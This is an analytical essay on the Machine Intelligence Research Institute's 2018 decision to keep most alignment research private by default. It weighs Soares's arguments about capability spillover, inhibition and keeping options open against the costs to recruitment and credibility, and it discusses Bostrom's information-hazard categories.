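# Alignment research kept private by default, and what it costs outside scrutiny

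## What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for most of its history did AI alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. On 22 November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone there explicitly decided to release them. Computer scientists ordinarily publish openly, and people expect a research charity to do the same. MIRI departed from that custom partly because it worried that its insights might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Donors, prospective recruits and other researchers were left to judge a research programme whose results they mostly could not read.

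MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name after its 2012 Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and in 2013 it shifted effort from public outreach to mathematical research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Alignment research differs from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whatever people use them for, but the two overlap. A theory of how an intelligent system should reason might help engineers control such a system, and it might also help them build one. Capability spillover is the use of an alignment result to make AI systems more powerful.

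### The public agenda and logical induction

MIRI had earlier set out its research programme in public, in 2014, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced a long report and six supporting papers. The programme later took the name "agent foundations", which distinguished it from a second agenda on machine learning. In the report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They thought that even extensive testing could not justify trusting such a system, because it might find strategies its programmers had never imagined. In their view, researchers first needed a precise statement of the problem the system should solve.

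Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for intelligence in general. They also restricted the agenda to tools useful for designing aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems of any kind, so in 2014 they evidently thought they could tell the two apart well enough to choose topics on that basis.

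One of those topics was how to assign a probability to a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as certain of the digit as of the sum. But a person who has not computed the digit can be uncertain about it without making a mistake.

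The theory treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day *n* represents a probability of 50 per cent that day. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a theorem-prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Each trader is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time grows at a manageable rate. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

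That single condition forces sensible beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) gave the intuition in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A trader can profit from any pattern that a fast program can find and that the prices don't reflect. Suppose the market kept charging 15 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" as *n* grew. About one such statement in ten is true, so a trader who sold one share of each would collect 15 cents per share and pay out 10 on average, and its profit would grow forever. If no fast method predicts the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. A price also can't swing up and down indefinitely, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

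Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet the condition, but they called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

MIRI valued logical induction for reducing confusion rather than for its usefulness. In the November 2018 announcement, Nate Soares, by then the institute's executive director, used the word "deconfusion" for research that lets people "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (Soares, 2018). His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a modern student. He wrote that a few years before logical induction, nobody could write down any theory of sane probabilities for mathematical facts, and now MIRI could. Although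 the paper was abstract, MIRI checked it for possible dangers before releasing it. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted, recalled that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous.

### From the 2014 agenda to the 2018 announcement

MIRI moved towards secrecy in stages. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) said that it would split its time between agent foundations and the machine-learning agenda, which Jessica Taylor led. Its approach to publication changed the following spring. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, to arrive sooner than they had before. MIRI planned to spend the year on new, exploratory research and was unsure how far this might also advance capabilities. It would keep the work out of public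 view "at least through late 2017" and reconsider in the autumn. MIRI said it had done some non-public research before. It also supported a general norm that research groups, when in enough doubt, should lean towards withholding results that could hasten AGI.

By December 2017, MIRI was raising money to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers who could help implement the new ideas (MIRI, 2017). In the same appeal, it listed "research closure", roughly the ability to keep findings inside a project, as one trait of an adequate AGI project. It still aimed to share new insights with leading developers. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) forecast the year's progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), but excluded research MIRI did not expect to make public soon.

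MIRI was therefore already dividing its work into public and private parts when it made its announcement in November 2018. The new rule extended the private part from one exploratory programme to most of what MIRI found and, unlike the 2017 arrangement, set no date for review.

### What MIRI described and what it withheld

Soares said the new directions came from separate ideas that he, Benya Fallenstein, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. The most ambitious theme was a search for new foundations for optimization that could replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI by adjusting a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent tends to produce systems that people cannot easily interpret, and MIRI wanted a method that would be transparent from the start. Soares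 did not promise that it would match the speed or efficiency of existing methods.

MIRI was also looking for parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. It was experimenting, too, with alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any yet put into a computational environment. The team built software to test its intuitions and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language close in style to mathematics. They often thought about the code in terms of type theory, a formal system that classifies expressions by what can be done with them.

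Soares wrote that MIRI would not distribute the technical details "anytime soon". He named no algorithm and described no experiment. He came closest to stating a research problem when, in the recruiting part of the post, he gave the example of whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper bound on the amount of optimization going on inside an optimizer. He did mention one result, a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He had stumbled on it while working on the new directions. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, or "at least, eventually". MIRI's review of 2018, published the next year, still listed the paper as forthcoming.

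Soares acknowledged that, for the moment, he had mostly abstract arguments that the work was reducing confusion, with weak support from concrete demonstrations. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the research only academically interesting.

### What "nondisclosed by default" meant

Soares stated that most results discovered within MIRI would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually based on "a specific anticipated safety upside". The words "most" and "usually" allowed for results outside the rule and for releases justified on other grounds. More importantly, the rule required a reason to release a result rather than a reason to withhold it, as publishing by default would, so results under the rule stayed private if nobody made a decision about them.

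More familiar kinds of secrecy work differently:

| Arrangement | How the information gets out |
|---|---|
| Total ban | It does not. |
| Embargo | A set date arrives and the restriction lapses. |
| Government classification | Officials declassify it under legal rules; until then they can clear selected people to see it and prosecute leakers. |
| Trade secrecy | The owner discloses it, usually when doing so no longer costs a commercial advantage. |
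| Nondisclosed by default | Someone inside the group decides to release it, usually for an expected gain in safety. |

MIRI expected its findings to reach AI developers eventually, because otherwise they could not affect how anyone builds AI. But nothing would be released automatically as time passed, and Soares foresaw "potentially very long delays". MIRI could also release a finding without publishing it. Soares listed the general public, other closed safety groups, and groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good as possible audiences.

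MIRI kept the decision about what to release. Soares named no committee, written test or outside reviewer. He said ideas from its closed retreats and research rooms would leave only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", if at all, and only with everyone's active support. A commenter on *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a 2019 post by the researcher Evan Hubinger, gave a looser reading: if all the researchers in a programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, with no need for bureaucracy. The same commenter warned that incentives in machine learning favour publication, so people may judge a result "obviously safe" on too little evidence. Both accounts give the researchers themselves a large say, but they differ on how hard it should be to approve a release.

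### Exceptions to the rule

Hubinger's post announced that, after an internship at OpenAI, he was joining MIRI to work on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it towards. His research would "remain public by default", and he and MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a "reasonable exception". He still intended to review each result for possible harm and publish whatever he did not think posed a meaningful risk.

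MIRI (2018) announced six days after the policy that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. It described his own research, on a language for writing complex programs with known desirable properties, as independent of the new directions. Kmett later wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work in private because he needed a lot more outside feedback. He also sometimes helped on the private projects.

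Agent foundations research also continued, much of it in public. Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, and Abram Demski published *Embedded Agency* in 2018, which recast the agenda around one problem, how to characterise good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, kept publishing too. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) named two lines of work as the most interesting public output of that year. They were Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical model of agents and their environments, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can represent.

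MIRI cautioned in the same update that its public work was "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole, which a reader of these papers could easily miss. It said the bulk of its other programmes was also nondisclosed by default. The private share had already been larger than Garrabrant expected in 2018. He had predicted a score of 3 for both decision theory and embedded world-models (how an agent models a world that contains it), but he gave the published work a 2 and a 1 respectively. MIRI told readers not to take those scores as a measure of its overall progress. It then stopped registering forecasts because it found it hard to predict what it would disclose in 2019.

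### First reactions

Readers discussed the policy on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a post linking to the announcement. Ben Pace thought keeping research private by default was sensible for a group that wanted to concentrate but a very bad strategy for outreach or building a field. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where keeping what people think about separate from what they discuss also has drawbacks. The commenter TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, understood the decision but disliked the prospect of duplicating insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson noted that newcomers prepare for the field by reading what MIRI publishes.

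Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* presented MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. That claim is too strong if it includes companies, since corporate laboratories have long kept results private. Axios also called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told the outlet that the step seemed useful, if only because "it generates data for the community" about its consequences. He did not say that other groups should copy it.

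OpenAI, then also a nonprofit, wrote in its 2018 charter that it currently published most of its AI research, but that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its traditional publishing in the future. It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. MIRI's policy went further, because the work it held back was safety research.

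## The arguments for keeping alignment research private

In the November 2018 announcement, Soares explained how he thought about the policy, but he did not claim that his argument would lead any rational person in his position to do the same. He began his summary by saying that MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That alone does not favour privacy, since an open group can hurry too. The case rests on five further arguments, which a reader can accept or reject separately: alignment results might speed up dangerous AI, researchers hold back when they expect to publish, early work goes faster without an audience, half-formed results are of little use to anyone else, and a group that waits can still publish later.

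### Capability spillover

MIRI hoped to understand optimization in a principled way, so that developers could aim a powerful AI system at a chosen task. Soares did not know whether that understanding would also help people build more powerful systems, and he used two examples from mathematics to illustrate the possible outcomes.

One example was interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores a number such as √2 to a fixed number of digits, and small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a quantity lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root lies between 1.378 and 1.450. The program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the true value cannot fall outside them. This guarantees a limit on the error but takes more computing time. To multiply two intervals, a simple program computes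 four products and keeps the smallest and the largest. Discovering interval arithmetic provides a new way of doing arithmetic with no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which machine learning depends. Soares wrote that if MIRI's results turned out like this, it should distribute them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

His other example was probability theory. It cannot pick out photographs of cats by itself, and an engineer doesn't need to think much about probability to build a neural network that can. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. The usual way to train an image classifier, for example, penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability. Soares thought it much less clear that distributing a theory of alignment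 widely would do good if the theory resembled probability theory in this way. He also thought it very difficult to predict which other ideas a given insight would unlock, so he favoured "conservatism and delay".

The two examples show that both outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is, and Soares offered no estimate. Publishing also helps other alignment researchers as well as the people building AI, so the two effects have to be compared. Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 LessWrong post about research into the inner workings of trained networks, disagreed about how they compare. One argued that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing is very good for relative progress. Another replied that "it's all one tech tree". On this view, understanding a network better helps people align it and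 strengthen it roughly equally, and the field often learns only years later which insights favoured alignment. That supports Soares's point that prediction is difficult. But if alignment and capabilities advance together, withholding a result also slows alignment work everywhere else, so secrecy helps only if the group that keeps the result can make enough use of it alone.

Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI researcher, doubted that sharing was dangerous in his own team's case. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses the year he spent on a small theoretical team that Soares loosely mentored. (Bird Concept and Raemon are forum names.) The team kept quiet on the theory that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities, and that if the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking would spread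 through their community to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa said the team "didn't have enough evidence to believe this" and should have shared more. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so a group could work in public until its results became impressive and then go private.

Soares's 2018 argument implies an answer, which is that an early insight may look unimpressive and still lead to something dangerous. Yet he later took a position close to Kwa's on interpretability. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought that making it private would hinder its growth, which he considered important. He thought it would need to go private later, because he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before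 they learned enough to prevent a catastrophe. A commenter on the post knew of only two papers in which interpretability results had improved language models, both recent and from the same laboratory. Soares considered interpretability unusually well suited to many people making small advances, which may explain why he was more willing to keep it open than MIRI's own theoretical work.

### Inhibition

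MIRI's researchers knew that an alignment idea might also help capabilities, and that finding out whether it would took a lot of effort. Soares wrote that many of them therefore shied away from having insights whose consequences they had not yet examined. He thought the ideas they avoided might well include most of the deep ones MIRI was looking for. Keeping results private lets researchers explore ideas that are only probably safe to share and assess the danger later, whereas a researcher who means to publish everything has to stick to ideas that are clearly safe.

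This argument holds even if the researchers' fears are wrong. Soares wrote that even when MIRI decided a worry had been "paranoid or silly", it had gained by assessing the worry before distributing an insight broadly rather than before mentioning it to a colleague. A comment on *What I'll be doing at MIRI* similarly described the policy as a way to remove pressure to make publication decisions too early, not to override what researchers concluded after thinking it through.

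The evidence consists of reports from the researchers themselves, including Soares. People who used MIRI's closed retreats and research rooms said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. Soares described no comparison of what closed and open sessions produced. The participants also knew what the sessions were supposed to achieve. A closed room relieves people of the fear of looking foolish as well as the fear of helping to advance AI capabilities, and it is impossible to tell from the reports how much each contributed.

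Even taken at face value, the reports support only confidential conversation, and many organisations discuss things in private and then publish their conclusions. To justify nondisclosure by default, MIRI has to assume that its researchers would keep holding back if they expected publication to follow unless someone objected. That is plausible for people who believe a single idea could do great harm, but the retreats did not test it.

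Secrecy can inhibit people too. Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that his team could share its own ideas at its discretion but needed Soares's approval to share Soares's ideas outside the project. The project was meant to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so the team struggled to say which ideas were whose. Kwa said they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which before sharing anything, and that this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. This suggests that a privacy rule can replace one sort of worry about ideas with another, though Kwa's team worked four years after the announcement, so its experience is evidence about how the norms later operated and not about the 2018 retreats.

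### Focus, and whether Faraday worked in private

Soares also argued that early research goes faster without an audience, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. People who expect readers keep translating new ideas into language those readers already use, which makes it harder to develop a new way of dividing up the subject. Soares observed that solitary or geographically isolated people had often done early-stage science, and that many startup founders report benefits from "stealth mode", in which a company keeps its work hidden. Ben Pace, in a reply to Bensinger's post, supported the argument by quoting the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who believed that working in isolation from 1945 to 1948 had taught him to rely on his own sense of a problem and not on consensus.

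Examples of this kind favour the conclusion, because people remember the isolated researchers who turned out to be right and forget those who spent years on a mistake that a colleague would have caught. The isolation was also temporary. The passage Pace quoted goes on to describe Grothendieck's welcome into the world of mathematics, and a startup must eventually show its product to customers. Besides, researchers can avoid an audience without a rule against releasing their work. MIRI could have excused its staff from writing papers, or let them post rough notes and ignore the replies. It was already encouraging them to worry less about wide appeal in their public work.

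Soares's main historical example was the physicist Michael Faraday. In his telling, Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena through an intuition he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read that work and condensed it into a few equations. Soares said MIRI's current research was at best like Faraday's journal. Most practical scientists could skip the journal and wait for Maxwell, so Faraday didn't need to urge them to read it.

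But Faraday published his research. In the preface to *Experimental Researches in Electricity, Volume 1*, he explained that fourteen series of his researches had appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal, over the previous seven years. He was reprinting them so that anyone who wanted the whole set could have it at a moderate price, with an index. The blog post *Mr. Faraday's (most excellent) experimental researches in electricity (1831)* (2008) puts the eventual total at over 25 articles. *Experimental researches in electricity. Volume III* reprints papers from the same journal dated 1846 to 1852, so he kept publishing there for two decades.

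Faraday also published before his ideas had settled. The historian of science William Whewell, writing while the series was still coming out, noted that Faraday had numbered his paragraphs continuously from 1 and had so far reached 1160. Whewell thought Faraday knew from the beginning that he was working on one great connected project, but that this unity "was not at first obvious" to others. Faraday was therefore publishing the sort of work Soares had in mind, before readers could see where it led.

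Maxwell worked from the printed papers. According to a biographical account in the engineering magazine *In Compliance*, he read the *Experimental Researches* after taking his degree in 1854 and always recommended that his students do the same. He was born in 1831, the year Faraday's series began, so Faraday could not have chosen him in advance as a trustworthy reader. The history supports Soares's narrower claim that most scientists could wait for the equations. But it does not support keeping the early work private, because Maxwell needed that work to write the equations and found it in a library. Under MIRI's policy, someone in Maxwell's position would have had to join MIRI or persuade someone there to share the work.

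### The low value of half-formed results

Soares also used the Faraday comparison to argue that outsiders would gain little from seeing MIRI's research early. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, MIRI's theory of how an agent should choose, and Soares said they were not supposed to, since the point was deconfusion. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood why it had written them, and he concluded that they were not benefiting much. Explaining unfinished ideas also takes time that MIRI could spend improving them. He wrote that not sharing would have felt like a much greater loss if the rest of the world had had the same confusions as MIRI and cared about them as much.

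This describes the average reader, but a research programme may depend on a few unusual ones. Donald Hobson, who had raised the concern about newcomers in a comment on Bensinger's post, pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably not yet researchers. He suggested that MIRI post material online once it understood an area well enough to be confident it was safe. If a formal paper would take too long, he wrote, "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated". Soares accepted that some outsiders were pursuing the same questions and that the policy would make collaborating with them harder. He considered this a real drawback and invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

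The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about spillover, because MIRI's results cannot be useless to others and dangerous to share at the same time. Soares's position is consistent if an idea is useless while it is rough and becomes powerful once someone distils it. But then an idea could go from too rough to be worth explaining to too powerful to release, without passing through a stage at which MIRI would publish it. MIRI would release it only if someone judged it to be as harmless as interval arithmetic, or found a safety benefit large enough to outweigh the risk, and Soares thought such consequences very hard to foresee.

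### Keeping options open

A group can publish a withheld result later, but it cannot take back a published one. Soares expected MIRI's future staff to know more than its present staff about where an insight would lead. If MIRI waited, its future staff could decide which findings to develop further in light of differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. They could also choose a different audience for each finding.

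However, delay also has permanent effects. If researchers could have started building on a result in 2019 but did not see it until 2021, they lost two years of possible work on it. Soares acknowledged this, writing that the later MIRI decided to publish a finding, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone would be to waste effort rediscovering it. The option to publish later is also useful only if somebody uses it, and MIRI's default did not require anyone to.

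*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a LessWrong essay of October 2023, argued that the fear of speeding up AI was paralysing the alignment community. One alignment researcher replied that not publishing was a clear win for an idea that, if true, people will necessarily discover in the course of building AGI. Whoever has the idea can keep thinking about it privately, then discuss it freely once somebody else has published it. The researcher was defending case-by-case decisions rather than a default like MIRI's. The same researcher published some work and withheld other work, and considered this far superior to a blanket policy, even though the decisions were stressful.

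### Which arguments depend on danger

Only the spillover argument claims that a result might do harm if it spread. The other arguments can apply to harmless results too. Researchers can hold back from pursuing ideas that turn out to be harmless. Writing up a theorem takes months even if it has no conceivable application, and an audience can distract the researcher. Half-formed results may be useless to others because they have no practical consequences. The argument for keeping options open does depend on possible harm, since nobody would need to reverse a release they didn't regret, but it requires only that MIRI has not yet ruled harm out.

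Outsiders therefore cannot conclude that MIRI thinks a result is dangerous just because MIRI has not disclosed it. The author may not have had time to explain it, or nobody may have assessed it. Determining whether a particular result is hazardous requires separate tests.

Press coverage and later discussion blurred this distinction. Axios gave one reason for the policy, that open publishing could aid progress towards an unchecked superintelligent machine. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* likewise attributed the decision to "concern about short timelines and advancing capabilities". Someone who knew only these accounts would probably think the policy was keeping many dangerous discoveries private, but Soares compared most of the work to rambling.

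### How the arguments depend on timelines

The essay's phrase also joins two concerns, timelines and spillover, that partly conflict. Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and Soares wrote that spillover matters less if they are short. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI in 2018, MIRI's theoretical results had little chance of influencing how people got there. Soares worried about ideas that might follow five or ten years after an insight. If AGI arrives in three years, there isn't time for a chain of discoveries that takes ten, and most of the effect of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to existing systems. The spillover argument is strongest when AGI is decades away and others have time to turn a theory of alignment into something more powerful.

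The arguments about speed are stronger when only a few years remain, because each month spent writing papers is a greater loss, as is each idea that a nervous researcher avoids. Soares also believed that naming the alignment problem precisely was a serial task, in which some confusions cannot clear up until others have. Adding people does not shorten such a task much, so outside help looks less valuable. Short timelines weaken the case for keeping options open, because postponing a decision for five years is useless if AGI arrives in four.

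Soares reported significant disagreement within MIRI about timelines, and did not want a policy that was safe only if they were short. The policy has some support either way, from concern about spillover if AGI is distant and from the need for speed if it is near. A change in forecasts would therefore change MIRI's reasons for the policy, but need not lead MIRI to drop it. But the need for speed is a weaker reason for privacy than it first appears, because the less time remains, the sooner useful results have to reach the people building AI, and the more serious it is if a group working alone pursues a wrong approach.

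Progress toward AGI could be sudden even if AGI is far off. The 2018 argument did not list sudden progress among its premises, but sudden progress would make a leak more serious. If a small group could reach overwhelming capability through a few key insights, one published idea might decide who gets there first, and nobody would have time to notice the mistake and respond. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* criticized Yudkowsky for having once expected something like this, a "seed AI" written by a small group that would then improve itself recursively, and complained that he had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. If AI advances mainly through larger computers and thousands of small improvements, any one theoretical insight contributes less, and withholding it gains less time.

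The case for secrecy also depends on the gap between competing projects. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argued that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". If a careful project leads by only six months, a disclosure that saves its rivals six months removes the lead. But rivals that close will soon build AGI without MIRI's help, so secrecy is worthwhile only if the careful project can do something decisive with the extra months.

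Both questions rest on a disagreement about what AGI requires. A commenter called rk, also replying to Bensinger, wondered whether one could take both sides seriously at once. If AGI still requires fundamental insights about intelligence, research into how intelligence works could hasten it, and researchers should share that work cautiously. If developers can reach AGI with roughly the methods they have, some research could help align those systems without contributing to the kind that depends on new insights. On that reasoning, how much to disclose depends on which kind of AI the research concerns, and a single default for a whole organisation is crude.

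### The costs Soares conceded

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder, and he expected the costs to be substantial.

| Cost | What Soares expected in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Attracting and evaluating new researchers becomes harder | MIRI would work hard to offset some of this |
| Researchers elsewhere no longer get useful insights as MIRI produces them | He was not very worried about it at the time |
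| MIRI gets less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other researchers | MIRI would probably pay it in full |
| Donors see less of the work, so raising money becomes harder | MIRI would probably pay it in full |
| Keeping research private brings social costs and logistical overhead | MIRI would probably pay it in full |

To offset the loss in recruitment, MIRI relied on meeting people in person. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and in the summer of 2018 it took six interns and 30 summer fellows. These programmes let MIRI assess candidates, but they were less useful to candidates who wanted to assess its new research before moving to Berkeley, as its most exciting projects required.

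Soares said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not applied the policy to most of its research years earlier. They had since come to matter less. Funding was still somewhat of a constraint, but less than before. Outreach had seemed to be what MIRI was best placed to do, but that was no longer so after the "Puerto Rico" meeting, a January 2015 conference that brought many AI researchers into the discussion of safety.

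Soares expected a significant net gain in research speed. But weaker recruitment and less feedback slow research down, so there is a net gain only if working privately speeds it up by more. Apart from the reports from closed sessions, he offered no measurement of the speedup or the losses, and the value of outside feedback to such a specialised group was open to dispute.

### Outreach and public credibility

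The list does not include public credibility. The fourth item comes closest, since donors who cannot see the work cannot tell whether it deserves support, and the unspecified "social costs" in the fifth might include some loss of reputation. But anyone else MIRI might want to convince has the same difficulty. Officials and AI developers have less reason to believe that current methods are dangerous when the people telling them so keep their best evidence private.

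Soares could leave this out because he did not think persuasion was MIRI's job. He agreed that well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable, but he thought it already made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by concern about AGI, and that MIRI would add more by working directly on the core problems. He also believed that persuasion works badly before ideas are clear. He recalled that discussions of AI risk in 1998 often went in circles, and he thought evangelism would have achieved little among serious scientists, who could tell that the concepts were still incoherent. The ideas spread once people had sorted out the concepts. By 2018, he thought, a 14-year-old could skip the old confusions by reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI.

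*Superintelligence* is an odd example to support a policy of nondisclosure, because it spread as a published book and others had argued about its subject in public for years before it appeared. Soares's reasoning better suits the end of a successful research programme. If MIRI produced a finished theory, developers could check it without taking MIRI's word. If the research stalled or AGI came first, MIRI would have warnings but no finished theory to support them. It would then depend on its credibility, and Soares had not counted lost credibility among the policy's drawbacks.

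A commenter on *What I'll be doing at MIRI* recalled advice to a friend who was looking for work in AI alignment: "Do not accept secrets lightly." The commenter warned that people who hold confidential information may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, for fear of letting something slip, and cannot tell others the true reasons for their beliefs. The commenter did not conclude that nobody should work at MIRI, but thought that for almost everyone involved, secrets made taking part in public discussion so burdensome that it was no longer worthwhile.

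## When a research result counts as an information hazard

The spillover argument concerns results that would be dangerous to spread. People in AI safety usually call such a result an "information hazard" or "infohazard". The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

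Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A training method that doesn't work is not an information hazard, even if it wastes an engineer's time. A group that keeps an untested idea secret doesn't yet know whether it has a hazard. Secrecy also makes this harder to find out, because fewer people can look for mistakes.

Calling something a hazard does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can do harm, but did not estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits. He thought that in many cases the best response was to ignore the hazard. Where a hazard did call for action, researchers could put less effort into the area, or release more information if the danger came from people having incomplete information. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that publishing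 what language models can and cannot do significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even though it may attract investment to the field.

Four of Bostrom's categories matter here. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared team may need only the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb, and sometimes it helps just to learn that somebody else has succeeded. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which helps a person who wants to do harm but has too many possibilities to search. A development hazard comes from progress in a whole field, whether or not any existing rival stands to gain, as when basic physics laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons. The trained weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned) could be a data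 hazard. The theory of alignment that Soares worries about, one resembling probability theory, would be both an idea hazard and a development hazard.

Secrecy can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom noted that trying to hide an idea can suggest to an adversary that it is valuable. A group that normally publishes gives outsiders that clue when it withholds one paper. Keeping research private by default, as MIRI does, gives them much less of a clue because the group withholds dull results along with dangerous ones.

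Bostrom also included information that harms the person who learns it. A dying mother may suffer from hearing that her son has been killed, and hearing the score may spoil a match for a football fan. Some commenters on *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion, use a separate word, "exfohazard", for an idea that would let other people greatly improve AI capabilities if it leaked. A warning protects the football fan, who can choose not to listen, but it doesn't protect against an exfohazard, because the engineer who reads it is unharmed and probably eager to read more. The group that has the idea must instead control who receives it and rely on those people not to misuse it or pass it on.

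### Who could find it, who could use it, and whether a defence exists

Bostrom's categories describe how information can do harm, but a researcher deciding whether to publish also needs to know whether publication would make the harm more likely. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes assessing this by comparing how much a publication helps people who would misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to prevent misuse.

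The effect of publishing a result depends largely on who would get the knowledge anyway. If attackers could discover it themselves or get it from one another, publishing adds little to the danger. Publishing also adds little benefit for defenders who could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that Facebook employs many AI researchers and might well find a defensive insight without help, in which case publishing it would help less than its author might suppose.

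Whether a result is hazardous also depends on who can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific insight is most useful to strong researchers who came close to finding it themselves. Releasing code helps less skilled people, since strong researchers could write their own from the paper, and releasing trained weights helps those who cannot afford the computing power to train a model.

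Finally, defenders need an effective defence that they can put in place at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe considered what would have happened had scientists published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan could have used it to build bombs, but a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker. A less extreme example is a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

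Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, whereas MIRI worried about developers who would build AGI without understanding it well enough to control it. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that their framework could also cover negligent users, and that the remedy might then be to fix the technology itself. When the framework is applied to alignment in this way, attackers and defenders are hard to tell apart. A laboratory that reads a paper on how AI systems form goals might use it to make its next model safer, more powerful or both. It is still worth asking who could find the result and who could use it, but the answer to both questions may be the same few companies.

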